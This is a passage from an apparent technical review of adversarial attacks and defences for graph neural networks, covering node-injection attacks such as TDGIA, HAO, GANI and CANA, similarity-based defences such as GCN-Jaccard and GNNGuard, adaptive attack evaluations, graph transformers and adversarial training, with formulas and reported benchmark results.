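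Changing only the feature limit can shift a result considerably. OPTI's rate on Citeseer is 95.0% when the fake paper may have as many words as the longest genuine one, but 87.0% when it has an average number of words.

NIPA's figures depend even more on such limits. In the paper on single-node injection, a rebuilt version of the attack reproduced the original results only with features that were not rounded to 0 and 1. With valid word features and no retraining, NIPA did about as badly on Citeseer as random choice. The paper attributes the original success to the continuous features. Chen and colleagues left NIPA out of their comparison because it had no public code and they would have had to redesign its decision process for evasion.

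AFGSM is at a disadvantage on graphs with continuous features because its formula can only set each feature to 0 or 1. It set every helpful feature to 1 in the comparison with G-NIA on Reddit and the product graph, while G-NIA could use the whole range. The limits on feature values can differ even for the same dataset. Zou and colleagues restricted fake features on Reddit to between −0.25 and 0.25, but in the Graph Robustness Benchmark, which scales the data differently, genuine features range from −0.98 to 0.99.

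### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng and colleagues, several of whom had also developed TDGIA, built the benchmark in 2021 to test attacks and defences under common rules. They kept most of the KDD Cup's conditions, including the black-box attacker and the limits on nodes, links and features. The main change is the inductive setting, in which the owner trains without the test nodes, whereas defenders in the competition could memorise them. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method.

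The benchmark has five graphs. The last column gives the average number of links for three groups of test nodes, which Zheng and colleagues call easy, medium and hard to attack.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Features | Classes | Links per node: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,680 | 5,148 | 302 | 7 | 1.5 / 3.0 / 5.2 |
| Citeseer | 3,191 | 4,172 | 768 | 6 | 1.0 / 1.7 / 3.8 |
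| Flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 500 | 7 | 5.0 / 6.0 / 11.0 |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 | 29.2 / 68.4 / 151.0 |
| AMiner (KDD Cup) | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 100 | 18 | 2.0 / 5.1 / 13.3 |

The groups are relative to each graph, so an "easy" node in Reddit has more than five times as many links as a "hard" one in Cora. All five graphs have continuous features, including Cora and Citeseer, where numbers computed by language models replace the original words. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about attacks that have to add or delete whole words.

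On AMiner, TDGIA ranked first among five injection attacks and SPEIT second. Random fake nodes came third, marginally ahead of two attacks that optimise features by gradient. Across the ten best-defended models, TDGIA lowered average accuracy from 59.1% to 52.4% on easy nodes, from 67.2% to 65.3% on medium nodes and from 73.7% to 73.2% on hard nodes. The larger drop on easy nodes fits TDGIA's strategy of concentrating links on nodes that have few.

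TDGIA's results also varied widely between runs. Over ten runs on the full test set, the undefended GAT's accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly seven points, so a single run could give a misleading ranking.

The most robust model on AMiner was a GAT with adversarial training, in which fake nodes are added during training so that the model learns to withstand them. TDGIA reduced its accuracy only from 67.9% to 67.7%. Adversarial training and layer normalisation, both general techniques, outperformed defences designed for graphs. However, GNNGuard, which prunes edges between dissimilar nodes, needed too much memory for a graph of this size, so the ranking does not show how well the attacks work against edge pruning.

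No type of undefended model was the most robust on all five graphs. GATs did well on several, although Ma and colleagues had found a GAT less robust than a GCN when they altered existing papers in Cora. Models that pass signals over many steps, such as APPNP, were more sensitive to injected nodes.

The benchmark's scores are not comparable with those from the TDGIA paper, even on the same graph. TDGIA reduced the weighted average by 8.1 points in the paper and by only 2.4 in the benchmark. The benchmark has about 198,000 test papers instead of 50,000, uses other models, and withholds the test papers during training. It also weights the models differently. The KDD Cup's formula gives 24% of the weight to the most robust model, while the benchmark's formula, with ten models, gives it 65%. The benchmark's most robust model was the GAT with adversarial training, which TDGIA hardly affected. With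 equal weights, TDGIA's reduction was 10.5 points in the paper and 5.8 in the benchmark.

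## Similarity-based defences and the injections designed to pass them, 2019 to 2023

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared the neighbours of target papers before and after several early attacks. The attacks added links more often than they removed them, and the new links tended to lead to papers with different words and a different topic, a pattern that a defender could use.

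In one case, Wu and colleagues let Nettack change both words and links for a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. Nettack changed only links, removing one to a similar paper and adding links to two papers that had no words in common with the target. Their explanation, which also follows from the influence weights, is that one new link brings in many words at once.

### GCN-Jaccard

Wu and colleagues first let a GCN learn a weight for every link while it trained on an attacked graph. This changed the GCN's classification of the target from wrong, with a confidence of 0.998, to correct, with a confidence of 0.912. Most links between papers with no words in common ended up with low weights.

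They concluded that a defender could skip the learning and simply delete such links. Their defence, now known as GCN-Jaccard, computes the Jaccard similarity of every linked pair:

J(u, v) = (words in both papers) / (words in at least one of them).

If two papers have 20 words each and share four of them, their Jaccard similarity (J) is 4/36, or 0.11, roughly the same as that of the neighbour that Nettack removed in the example. The defence deletes every link between papers that share no words (J = 0) and then trains the GCN as usual.

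Deleting these links barely changed accuracy on clean graphs (80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML, 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer). Under Nettack, it raised the share of 40 targets that the GCN classified correctly from 2.5% on both datasets to 60% on Cora-ML and 77.5% on Citeseer. Results were similar for three other attacks.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a 2020 review, tested the GCN-Jaccard defence against Meta-attack, which lowers accuracy on the whole graph. With changes equal to 25% of the links, a plain GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 38.4% on one graph and from 74.5% to 44.3% on another. GCN-Jaccard's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 64.6% and from 74.8% to 72.5% on the same two graphs.

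None of these attacks accounted for the defence. One shared word makes J greater than zero, so an attacker who knows the rule only has to choose partners that share at least one word with the target.

### GNNGuard

GCN-Jaccard compares the original words once, before training. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the comparison inside the network and repeated it at every layer. Their defence works with any graph neural network that passes signals along links, and it reduces the weight of suspicious links as well as deleting some:

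```
s_uv = cosine similarity of h_u and h_v
a_uv = ( s_uv / Σ_w s_uw ) · N/(N + 1)     for a neighbour v
a_uu = 1/(N + 1)                           for the node itself

delete the link if  σ( [a_uv, a_vu] · W ) < P0

where h   = the numbers that the layer receives for a node
      w   runs over the neighbours of u
      N   = the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity
      W   = learned weights
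      σ   = a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1
      P0  = a threshold that the owner sets
```

For example, a target might have three genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a fake neighbour with a similarity of 0.05. The similarities add up to 1.25 and N is 4, so the fake neighbour gets a weight of (0.05/1.25) · 4/5 = 0.032. In a plain average over the five nodes, its weight would be 0.2. The pruning rule may then remove it. Each layer also mixes its weights with those of the previous layer, because training can become unstable if many links disappear at once.

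Zhang and Zitnik tested the defence against direct Nettack attacks that changed only links, retraining the model afterwards. The GCN classified these shares of 40 targets correctly:

| | Cora | Citeseer | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 0.525 | 0.435 | 0.305 |
| GNNGuard | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.425 |

They describe the defended accuracy as comparable to the accuracy without an attack, which was 0.826 on Cora and 0.721 on Citeseer. But those figures seem to cover the whole test set, whereas the model had classified all 40 targets correctly before the attack. Even with the defence, it misclassified more than a quarter of the targets on both graphs.

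On ogbn-arxiv, the GCN's score was 0.350 when GNNGuard only changed the weights and 0.425 when it also deleted links. In a case study on the same graph, Nettack added four fake citations between a paper on peer-to-peer networks and papers on artificial intelligence. GIN, another graph neural network, then labelled the peer-to-peer paper as artificial intelligence. After GIN was retrained with GNNGuard on the same altered graph, it labelled the paper correctly again.

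### Turning an added link into an injected node

An attacker who injects a paper into a citation graph chooses its words and could make it resemble the target. Up to 2021, attackers mostly had no reason to do this, which made the injected papers easy to filter out. Chen and colleagues explained why in 2022 by converting graph modification attacks into injection attacks.

Suppose a modification attack links the target u to an existing paper v. An attacker who can only inject nodes adds a fake paper w, links it to both u and v, and chooses its features so that the target's scores come out the same. In a one-layer GCN without a ReLU, the two signals that have to match are

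```
through the added link:     X_v / √( (d_u + 1)(d_v + 1) )
through the fake paper:     X_w / √( (d_u + 1) · 3 )

so  X_w = √( 3/(d_v + 1) ) · X_v
```

where d is the number of neighbours before the attack plus one, and the 3 comes from the fake paper's two links and its self-loop. If v had two neighbours, X_w is 0.87 times X_v. The fake paper is a faint copy of v, which is possible with continuous features but not with 0/1 word indicators. With more layers the formula is longer, because v's words also reach the target through w.

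The attacker can then optimise the fake paper's features further. Chen and colleagues used this to prove that, without a defence, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best modification attack, with no more fake nodes than the modification attack makes changes. The proof assumes a linear model with fixed weights, a graph without isolated nodes, small budgets and that both attackers find their best strategy.

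This way of counting favours injection, because a fake node brings two links and a full set of features but uses no more of the budget than one added link. The theorem is also consistent with the toy example of averaging over neighbours, in which injection took five nodes and alteration three. In that example, the attacker could change a node's score from +1 to −1, whereas Chen and colleagues let a modification attack move each feature by only a small ε.

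### Why pruning stops these injections

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so in the one-layer case the scaled-down copy of v is exactly as similar to the target as v is. The similarity then falls as the attacker optimises the copy, because the features that push the target towards a wrong class also make the fake paper unlike the target. A modification attack can only link the target to existing papers, which limits how dissimilar the new neighbour can be.

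Chen and colleagues measured the effect with node-centred homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. When they plotted this measure for all nodes, injection produced a separate cluster of unusually low values, while modification shifted the distribution only slightly.

Their second theorem concerns a defender who deletes every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity among the genuine links. Against this defender, an injection attack derived from added links does no more damage than the original modification attack. The theorem needs several further assumptions:

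- The original attack only adds links.
- The attacker's surrogate is linear and has seen at least one labelled node from every class.
- The attacker optimises the fake features with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and keeps the values within the permitted range.
- A node's features depend only on its class, with the value 1 in the entry for that class and −1/(C − 1) in the others, where C is the number of classes.

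The last assumption is the least realistic. On such a graph, anyone could read the label from the features alone. The proof also excludes, as unlikely, the case in which the optimised fake node's similarity to the target still exceeds the threshold. The theorem is best read as an explanation of the mechanism; the evidence that the mechanism matters on real graphs comes from the experiments.

### A reward for similarity

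Chen and colleagues' remedy for the attacker is the harmonious adversarial objective, or HAO. An ordinary injection attack minimises a loss L_attack, which falls as the model's predictions get worse. HAO subtracts a reward for similarity:

minimise L_attack − λ · (average homophily of the fake nodes).

The weight λ sets how much the reward counts. Chen and colleagues considered a strict limit on similarity instead, but ordinary optimisation makes the fake nodes so different from their neighbours that such a limit would remove all their links.

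A small example shows the trade-off. Each paper has two features, one that speaks for the true class and one for a rival class, and the target's features are (1, 0). The attacker adds one fake paper, linked only to the target, whose features form a vector of length 1. Its similarity to the target is then its first feature, and its push towards the rival class is the second feature minus the first. Maximising push + λ · similarity gives:

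| λ | Features of the fake paper | Similarity | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0 |

A defender who deletes links with a similarity of 0.1 or less disconnects the first two fake papers. The third stays connected and keeps a little more than half of its original effect, while the fourth stays connected but has no effect. The attacker therefore wants the smallest λ that gets the fake node past the filter.

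### 38 defence models on six datasets

Chen and colleagues tested five injection methods, each with and without HAO. These included TDGIA, which concentrates its links on vulnerable targets, and a plain PGD attack with random links. The attacker developed the fake nodes on a three-layer GCN and never saw the models under attack, which had been trained on clean data.

The 38 models were versions of six networks: the ordinary GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT; two homophily defenders, GNNGuard and a GAT that ignores dissimilar neighbours; and RobustGCN, which is designed to stabilise the network's internal values. Some versions also used layer normalisation, adversarial training or both.

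For each group of defences, Chen and colleagues reported only the accuracy of the best model. This is a demanding test for an attack, because one robust model is enough to make it look weak. On Cora, the attacker could add 60 fake papers with up to 20 links each, which is 2.2% more papers but 23% more links. The best accuracies in per cent were:

| | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Lowest under any attack with HAO |
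|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily defenders | 85.74 | 83.44 | 56.95 | 42.18 |
| All models with one protective measure | 86.00 | 83.44 | 73.38 | 61.59 |
| Models with combined measures | 87.29 | 85.72 | 79.45 | 75.25 |

An MLP, which ignores citation links, reached 61.75% accuracy. A homophily defender scored lower than that when the attacker used HAO.

The best model in a group can change between attacks, so the results for a single model are clearer. GNNGuard's accuracy was 83.61% without an attack, 83.44% under TDGIA and 50.79% under TDGIA with HAO. It resisted the original attack almost entirely because the attacker did not consider similarity.

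The combined defences were much more robust. Under TDGIA with HAO, the best of them was a GCN that used layer normalisation and adversarial training and deleted no links. A faster version of GNNGuard with the same two additions reached 77.93%, so most of its robustness evidently came from these general techniques.

These defences did less well on ogbn-arxiv, where Chen and colleagues also ran an attack with 120 fake papers against 800 chosen targets, allowing 15 links per target. The best combined defence's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 39.5% under an improved version of TDGIA with HAO. An MLP reached 52.5%.

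HAO even helped on Chameleon, where only about a quarter of links join nodes of the same class. Under TDGIA, the best homophily defender's accuracy was 61.95% without HAO and 46.36% with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks learn some hidden form of homophily. A simpler explanation is that Chameleon's linked nodes tend to have similar features. In the paper's own statistics, its average homophily by feature similarity is 0.62, slightly higher than Cora's 0.59. Both a filter that compares features and an attack designed to pass it can therefore work on Chameleon.

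### What the attacker gives up

Against a model that doesn't delete links, the reward for similarity only restricts the attacker. Chen and colleagues found that HAO weakened attacks on an undefended GCN, and that increasing λ weakened them further.

In the detailed results on Cora, HAO also weakened attacks on some protected models that don't prune. MetaGIA, one of the five attacks, reduced the accuracy of a GCN with adversarial training and layer normalisation to 59.2% without HAO and 67.0% with it.

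Averaged over all the models, HAO still made the attacks more effective, but by much less than it did against homophily defenders. On Cora, it lowered the average accuracy under TDGIA from 66.9% to 65.2%, and under the PGD attack from 61.1% to 56.6%. Its value to an attacker depends mainly on how likely the model's owner is to filter links by similarity.

### GANI: fake papers with typical words

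HAO makes a fake node similar to its neighbours, but the node can still stand out in other ways. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *GANI*, objected that it might have an unusual number of links, or feature values that no genuine node has. Their attack imitates the statistics of the genuine nodes instead:

1. Give each fake node the degree of a randomly chosen genuine node, up to twice the average.
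2. Assign it a random class, and give it the words that occur most often in that class. The number of words equals the average for genuine nodes. If the features are continuous, each non-zero entry gets its average non-zero value within the class.
3. Choose its neighbours with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 40 possible sets of links, recombines and randomly alters them over 100 rounds, and favours the sets that cause the most errors on a linear surrogate.

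If two sets cause the same number of errors, GANI selects the one that leaves the targets with a smaller share of neighbours from their own class. The fake papers link only to papers of other classes. GANI therefore reduces label homophily by design, while HAO preserves feature similarity.

In GANI's setting, the owner retrains the model after the attack. Adding fake papers equal to 5% of Cora reduced the GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 77.3%. The accuracy of GCN-Jaccard, which deletes links between dissimilar papers, fell from 83.6% to 78.4%. The deletions made little difference, presumably because a fake paper made up of a topic's most common words shares at least one word with many others.

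GANI reduced accuracy mainly through its choice of links. Accuracy fell to 79.5% with random words and optimised links. With random links, it was 83.0% whether the words were random or chosen by GANI.

GANI did more damage than five earlier attacks in nearly every test, but Fang and colleagues had to adapt those attacks to their own rules. TDGIA, for example, had to copy the features of genuine nodes instead of optimising its own, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original method would perform.

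Fang and colleagues also ran DOMINANT, a program that looks for nodes with unusual links or features. They let it flag as many nodes as they had injected, and it flagged none of the fake ones. But all fake papers assigned to the same class have identical words, so the roughly 124 fakes in Cora have only seven different word lists. A simple search for duplicates would expose them, although Fang and colleagues note that an attacker could add some randomness.

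DOMINANT's scores point to the same problem. It rated a random fake node as more unusual than a random genuine one only 32% of the time on Cora and 20% on Pubmed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The fake nodes looked too typical, so a defender who searched for the most typical nodes would have done much better than chance.

### CANA: fake nodes with typical neighbourhoods

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, ran five general-purpose outlier detectors on the nodes that G-NIA, the trained generator for single-node attacks, had added to a graph of Amazon products. The detectors found 98% of these nodes on average, and still found 91% when the attack used HAO.

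Tao and colleagues consider fake nodes camouflaged when their neighbourhoods follow the same distribution as those of genuine nodes. A node's neighbourhood consists of the node itself and everything within two steps of it, including features and links.

Their method, CANA, can be added to existing attacks. It trains a discriminator, as Greedy-GAN did in 2018, but this one judges neighbourhoods instead of single nodes' features. The attacker then minimises

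L_attack + α · L_camouflage + β · L_diversity.

The second term is small when the discriminator classifies the fake neighbourhoods as genuine. The third rewards differences between the fake nodes, which prevents the kind of duplication found in GANI. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms.

On the product graph, CANA roughly doubled the average error rate that G-NIA caused, from 25.5% to 50.9%, across the five detectors, GNNGuard and adversarial training. On ogbn-arxiv, the one citation graph in the tests, the average error rates in per cent were:

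| | PGD | TDGIA | G-NIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 34.1 | 32.8 | 32.5 |
| With HAO | 50.8 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| With CANA | 53.7 | 38.7 | 35.4 |

Without an attack, the error rate was 30.8%. CANA's advantage over HAO here was between one and five points, and it did not hold against every defence. Against GNNGuard, the error rate under TDGIA was 36.0% with HAO and 30.2% with CANA. On Reddit, the rates were 50.5% and 25.8%. CANA usually did better than HAO against GNNGuard with the other two attacks, so it caused more errors in five of the nine combinations of attack and graph. Against the five outlier detectors, CANA caused more errors than HAO in every test.

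CANA made attacks less effective when the defence did not involve detection. Against adversarial training on ogbn-arxiv, G-NIA caused an error rate of 52.9% on its own and 44.2% with CANA.

Tao and colleagues targeted 20% of the nodes in each graph and injected one fake node per target, which added 33,869 fake papers to ogbn-arxiv. An owner might miss the individual fakes but would hardly overlook a sudden increase of a fifth in the number of papers.

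### When the right answer changes too

HAO, GANI and CANA all make an attack harder to notice, but none checks whether the target's original label is still the best one on the altered graph. Gosch and colleagues argued in 2023 that this matters when counting successful attacks, because even a few new links can replace most of a low-degree node's neighbourhood.

Their definition compares the model with a reference classifier, which stands in for the right answer. If the two agree on a target before the attack, the altered graph is adversarial only if the model's prediction changes and the reference classifier's does not. If only the reference classifier's prediction changes, the model is "over-robust", meaning that its prediction stays the same despite a change to the graph that should have altered it.

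Gosch and colleagues used the best possible classifier as the reference on their artificial graphs. For most nodes, its answer changed on a large share of the altered graphs that the usual budgets allow. All the graph neural networks they tested were over-robust, meaning that they kept some predictions the same even where the reference classifier's answer changed. This over-robustness made up a considerable part of what the usual tests would have counted as robustness.

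Suppose an attack changes the model's prediction for 80 of 100 targets, and the reference classifier also changes its answer for 50 of those 80. The usual success rate is 80%, but only 30 of the changes are mistakes by the model. A defence that cut the changed predictions from 80 to 20 would leave at least 30 predictions unchanged that should have changed, even though it would look like a great improvement.

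A model that always predicts the same class is an extreme case, since no attack can change its prediction. The MLP is a milder one, since neither fake nodes nor genuine new citations can affect it. Homophily defenders may have some of the same weakness, because they also discard genuine, potentially informative links between dissimilar papers.

Gosch and colleagues made the networks much less over-robust by combining them with label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the links. This did not lower the networks' accuracy or their resistance to truly adversarial changes. They also proved that, under their definitions, a classifier for a newly added node can be as accurate and as robust as possible at the same time.

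The objection has limits for injected papers, because Gosch and colleagues studied only links added to or removed from the target, and their reference classifier treats every link as genuine evidence. A fake citation does not change a paper's topic, but in a social network where the label is community membership, new links may well change the correct label.

For a citation graph, an attack's success rate still measures how often the owner assigns wrong labels, but the figures reported for HAO, GANI and CANA do not show how many of these errors a better model could have avoided.

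## Testing defences with attacks designed against them, since 2022

GNNGuard lost almost no accuracy to TDGIA's fake papers, but it lost about 33 points once Chen and colleagues made those papers resemble their neighbours. The modified attack was adaptive, meaning that its designers knew what kind of defence it would face. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack.

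In the usual test, researchers compute an attack on an ordinary GCN and then run the defended model on the altered graph. If the attack adds ten links and the defence deletes eight of them, the defended model looks robust, although an attacker who knew the deletion rule could have chosen ten links that the defence would keep.

In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, attacks optimised on one model lost most of their advantage over a simple baseline when copied to a defended model. The baseline picks links by the degree and features of the nodes, without gradients or a surrogate. With one link change on Cora and no retraining, it flipped 13% of an undefended GCN's predictions, while six more elaborate attacks flipped 26% to 32%. Against GNNGuard, the baseline flipped 6.3% and the others 6.7% to 8.4%. On Citeseer, none of the six beat the baseline against GNNGuard. Because these attacks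 were optimised on a different model, GNNGuard's low error rates are weak evidence of how it would perform against a better-informed attacker.

Researchers who work on image classifiers had learned earlier to test defences with attacks designed against them. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that one study bypassed ten methods for detecting attacks, and another broke seven of nine defences that had merely made the gradients useless to the attacker.

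### Seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences before running any experiments, usually picking the most cited one in each category. Of the seven, only GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard compare the features of linked nodes.

SVD-GCN cleans the graph before training. An adjacency matrix is a sum of simple patterns, one for each eigenvector, and the size of the eigenvalue determines how much a pattern contributes. SVD-GCN keeps only the r strongest patterns, because Nettack's changes show up mostly in the weak ones.

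Pro-GNN cleans the graph during training. It starts with a copy S of the adjacency matrix A, and adjusts S together with the GCN's weights to keep this sum small:

```
training loss
+ β1 · (squared distance between S and A)
+ β2 · (feature differences between nodes linked in S)
+ β3 · (sum of the singular values of S)
+ β4 · (sum of the entries of S)
```

The last two terms favour a matrix with few strong patterns and few links.

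RGCN changes the network itself. It represents each hidden value as a normal distribution and multiplies it by e^(−γ·variance), so that uncertain values count for less. With γ = 1, a variance of 0.1 leaves 90% of the value and a variance of 2 leaves 14%.

Soft-Median-GDC first replaces the links with weights from a random walk with restarts. It then replaces a GCN's weighted average with one that favours nodes near the median of the neighbourhood. It multiplies the weight of a node at distance c from the median by a factor proportional to e^(−c/T), apart from a correction for the number of features. A smaller T reduces the influence of distant nodes more.

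This kind of averaging protects against extreme features, as the toy example from the beginning shows. A target and its three neighbours all score +1, and a fake neighbour scores −5. The plain average is −0.2, so the prediction flips. The median is +1, so with T = 0.5 the fake node's factor is e^(−12), and the average stays at almost exactly +1. The method does not protect against a majority of fake neighbours. If fake scores can't go below −1, five fake nodes flip the prediction under either rule, because they outnumber the four genuine nodes and move the median to −1.

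During training, GRAND sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero, averages the remaining features across neighbours up to several steps away, and passes the result to an MLP. The loss penalises differences between the MLP's predictions for different random versions of the same graph.

### Building an adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues give a recipe with six steps:

1. Work out which part of the defence is supposed to stop an attack.
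2. Try simple attacks first. One is a brute-force search that tests every single link change near the target on the defended model, makes the most damaging one and repeats.
3. Run a gradient attack through the defended model. For poisoning, the gradient should also pass through the training process.
4. Fix the gradients. If part of the defence blocks or distorts them, replace or remove that part while computing the attack, then test the result on the complete defence.
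5. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets better. For attacks on the whole test set, it should also level off once a node is misclassified, much as TDGIA's loss does.
6. Tune the attack's own settings. Meta-attack, for example, became stronger when the attacker's copy of the model used a different training algorithm.

Adapting an attack to GCN-Jaccard only requires excluding links that the filter would delete. A first working attack took about half an hour, compared with three days for SVD-GCN.

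Against Pro-GNN, the attack's changes to the graph at first worked only if the owner retrained the model with the same random starting values as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies of the model from different starting values and using a randomly chosen copy at each step of the attack. They also dropped the term for singular values during the attack, and started one version of the attack from changes that already worked against a plain GCN.

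### SVD-GCN step by step

Attacks designed for a GCN waste much of their budget against SVD-GCN, because the defence removes many of the links they add. Gradient attacks that differentiate through the defence don't work well either, because tiny changes to the graph can alter the eigenvectors a lot and make the gradients unstable.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating the eigenvectors. They computed them once on the clean graph and estimated how much of each new link the defence would keep:

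```
P    = Σ v_k v_kᵀ         over the r eigenvectors that the defence keeps
W_ij = ( P_ii + P_jj ) / 2

cleaned( A + ΔA )  ≈  cleaned( A ) + ΔA ∘ W
```

Here ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. P_ii lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the kept patterns represent the links of node i. The attacker can take the gradient for each possible link as usual and multiply it by W. The same weights improve other attacks. Nettack adds the logarithm of W to its score for each link, and the brute-force search skips links with W below 0.2.

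Suppose two review papers each have links to nine ordinary papers, which have no other links. Four patterns describe this graph completely, so SVD-GCN with r = 4 leaves it unchanged. P is 1 for each review and 1/9 for each ordinary paper. An attacker can add one of two links:

| New link | Estimated share kept, W | Actual share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Between ordinary papers from different groups | 0.11 | 0.25 |
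| From an ordinary paper to the other review | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The estimates are too low, but they rank the links correctly, which is what the attacker needs. SVD-GCN removes most of the first link and none of the second.

The attacks on real citation graphs worked the same way, by connecting papers that already had many links. On Cora-ML, changes equal to 2% of the links brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%. SVD-GCN's developers had tried their own adaptive attack, based on Nettack, but it did far less damage, which shows that an adaptive test can still be too weak.

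### What happened to the seven defences

The tests used five random splits each of Citeseer and a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 papers. Some attacks aimed to lower accuracy on the whole test set, with budgets of up to 15% of the links. Others each aimed at a single node, with budgets of up to twice that node's degree. Each split had 120 of these target nodes, with degrees from 1 to 25. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with and without retraining.

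The summary measure for an attack on the whole test set was the area between the curve of accuracy against budget and the accuracy of an MLP, up to the point where the two crossed. For single targets, it was the whole area under the curve.

Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40% on average compared with attacks copied from a GCN, and the reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The 40% refers to area, not to percentage points of accuracy.

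Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN in attacks on the whole test set, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML, so a result on one graph may not hold on another.

The most damaging changes depended on the defence. Against GNNGuard, the attacks linked papers with very similar features and deleted more links than usual. Chen and colleagues had already got past the similarity check in the same way with a different kind of attack, which added fake papers.

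The comparison with the GCN may even favour the defences. Researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, while the adaptive attacks were first attempts. Better adaptive attacks could lower the defences' results further.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. If one of these graphs removes a defence's advantage over a GCN, the defence is not robust, and no new attack is needed to show it. The graphs designed against Pro-GNN were especially damaging to other models. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because when the attacks were compared across models, the attack designed for a model damaged it most in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed a test that used only the graphs designed against the other defences.

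### What edge attacks leave open

All these attacks changed only links, so the results don't show how the seven defences would cope with fake nodes or altered words.

The two-review example suggests that the answer could differ. If an attacker adds a fake paper with a single link, SVD-GCN keeps 14% of that link when it goes to an ordinary paper, but all of it when it goes to a review. SVD-GCN might therefore weaken attacks that add a single fake neighbour to a poorly connected target. But adding many fake neighbours to one target makes it well connected, and the defence tends to keep the links of well-connected nodes. A test would be needed to show which effect is stronger on a real graph.

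SVD-GCN was the only one of the seven defences whose developers had considered altered features. It applies the same cleaning to the table of words. In preliminary experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that it had no considerable advantage over a plain GCN, even when the feature changes were not adaptive. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still describes far less work on defences against feature attacks than on defences against changed links.

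The HAO attack by Chen and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for injected papers, but it is only partly adaptive because the attacker computes the fake features on an undefended GCN. Computing them with gradients taken through GNNGuard itself might do more damage.

### Injecting nodes into graph transformers

In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) ran adaptive injection attacks on this newer type of model. In most graph transformers, every node can draw information directly from every other node, and extra inputs, such as the number of steps between two nodes, represent the links.

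Shortest-path distances block an ordinary gradient attack because they can only be whole numbers of steps. Foth and colleagues replaced them with a continuous version during the attack. If the attack gives a possible link a probability of 0.1, the link counts as a path of length 10 and hardly shortens any route, while a link with probability 1 has its normal length of 1. For a distance of 2.4, the model adds 60% of its learned value for two steps to 40% of its value for three.

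One attack treats node injection as a change of links. Candidate nodes start out isolated, and the attack searches for the best links to them. Each candidate also has a probability of being in the graph. If it has possible links to two genuine nodes, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, its own probability is the chance that at least one of those links exists, 1 − 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.6. At the end, the attack samples definite links and discards every candidate that is still isolated.

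The injection tests used news stories from two fact-checking datasets, one on politics and one on celebrities. Each graph contains a story and the users who retweeted it, and the model classifies the story as real or fake. The attacker adds retweets by users from other graphs, without changing those users' features.

Changes equal to 2% of the links could halve a transformer's accuracy. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, though the transformer SAN was surprisingly robust on both datasets. Attacks transferred from a GCN usually did much less damage than adaptive ones, as was also the case with changed links.

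These results can't be applied directly to Cora. The models classified whole graphs instead of single nodes, and the attacker could choose which users to add but not their features. An attacker who can also write the fake node's text has more freedom.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the owner attacks the model repeatedly while it is learning:

minimise over θ ( maximum over permitted graphs Ĝ of the training loss on Ĝ ).

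In practice, the owner computes a new attack on the current model at each step, updates the weights on the altered graph and repeats.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training for three reasons. If the attacker has already poisoned the graph, adversarial training would teach the model to keep its predictions stable around bad data. An adaptive poisoning attack would have to account for every attack computed during training, which would take a great deal of computation. Finally, the gains reported so far seemed to come from other techniques, such as self-training.

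*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by Gosch and colleagues, confirmed the last suspicion. On Cora, adversarial training without self-training could even make a GCN less robust. They then repeated the experiments in the inductive setting, where the model can't memorise the test papers, and replaced the GCN with a more flexible network called GPRGNN. It first turns each paper's words into class scores H and then computes

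softmax( γ₀·H + γ₁·Â·H + γ₂·Â²·H + … ).

The network learns the numbers γ, so training can change how much each distance counts, which isn't possible in a GCN. If only γ₀ is non-zero, the network is an MLP.

The attack in the table is PR-BCD, a gradient attack that handles large graphs by considering a random sample of possible links at a time. Its budget was a quarter of the number of links of the attacked papers. The attacker knew the trained model, so the attack was adaptive. The figures are accuracies in per cent without and with the attack:

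| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 79.9 → 44.1 | 72.0 → 38.0 | 77.4 → 39.3 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 81.8 → 52.0 | 74.2 → 45.9 | 78.8 → 42.7 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.9 → 66.3 | 72.6 → 64.3 | 80.4 → 68.8 |

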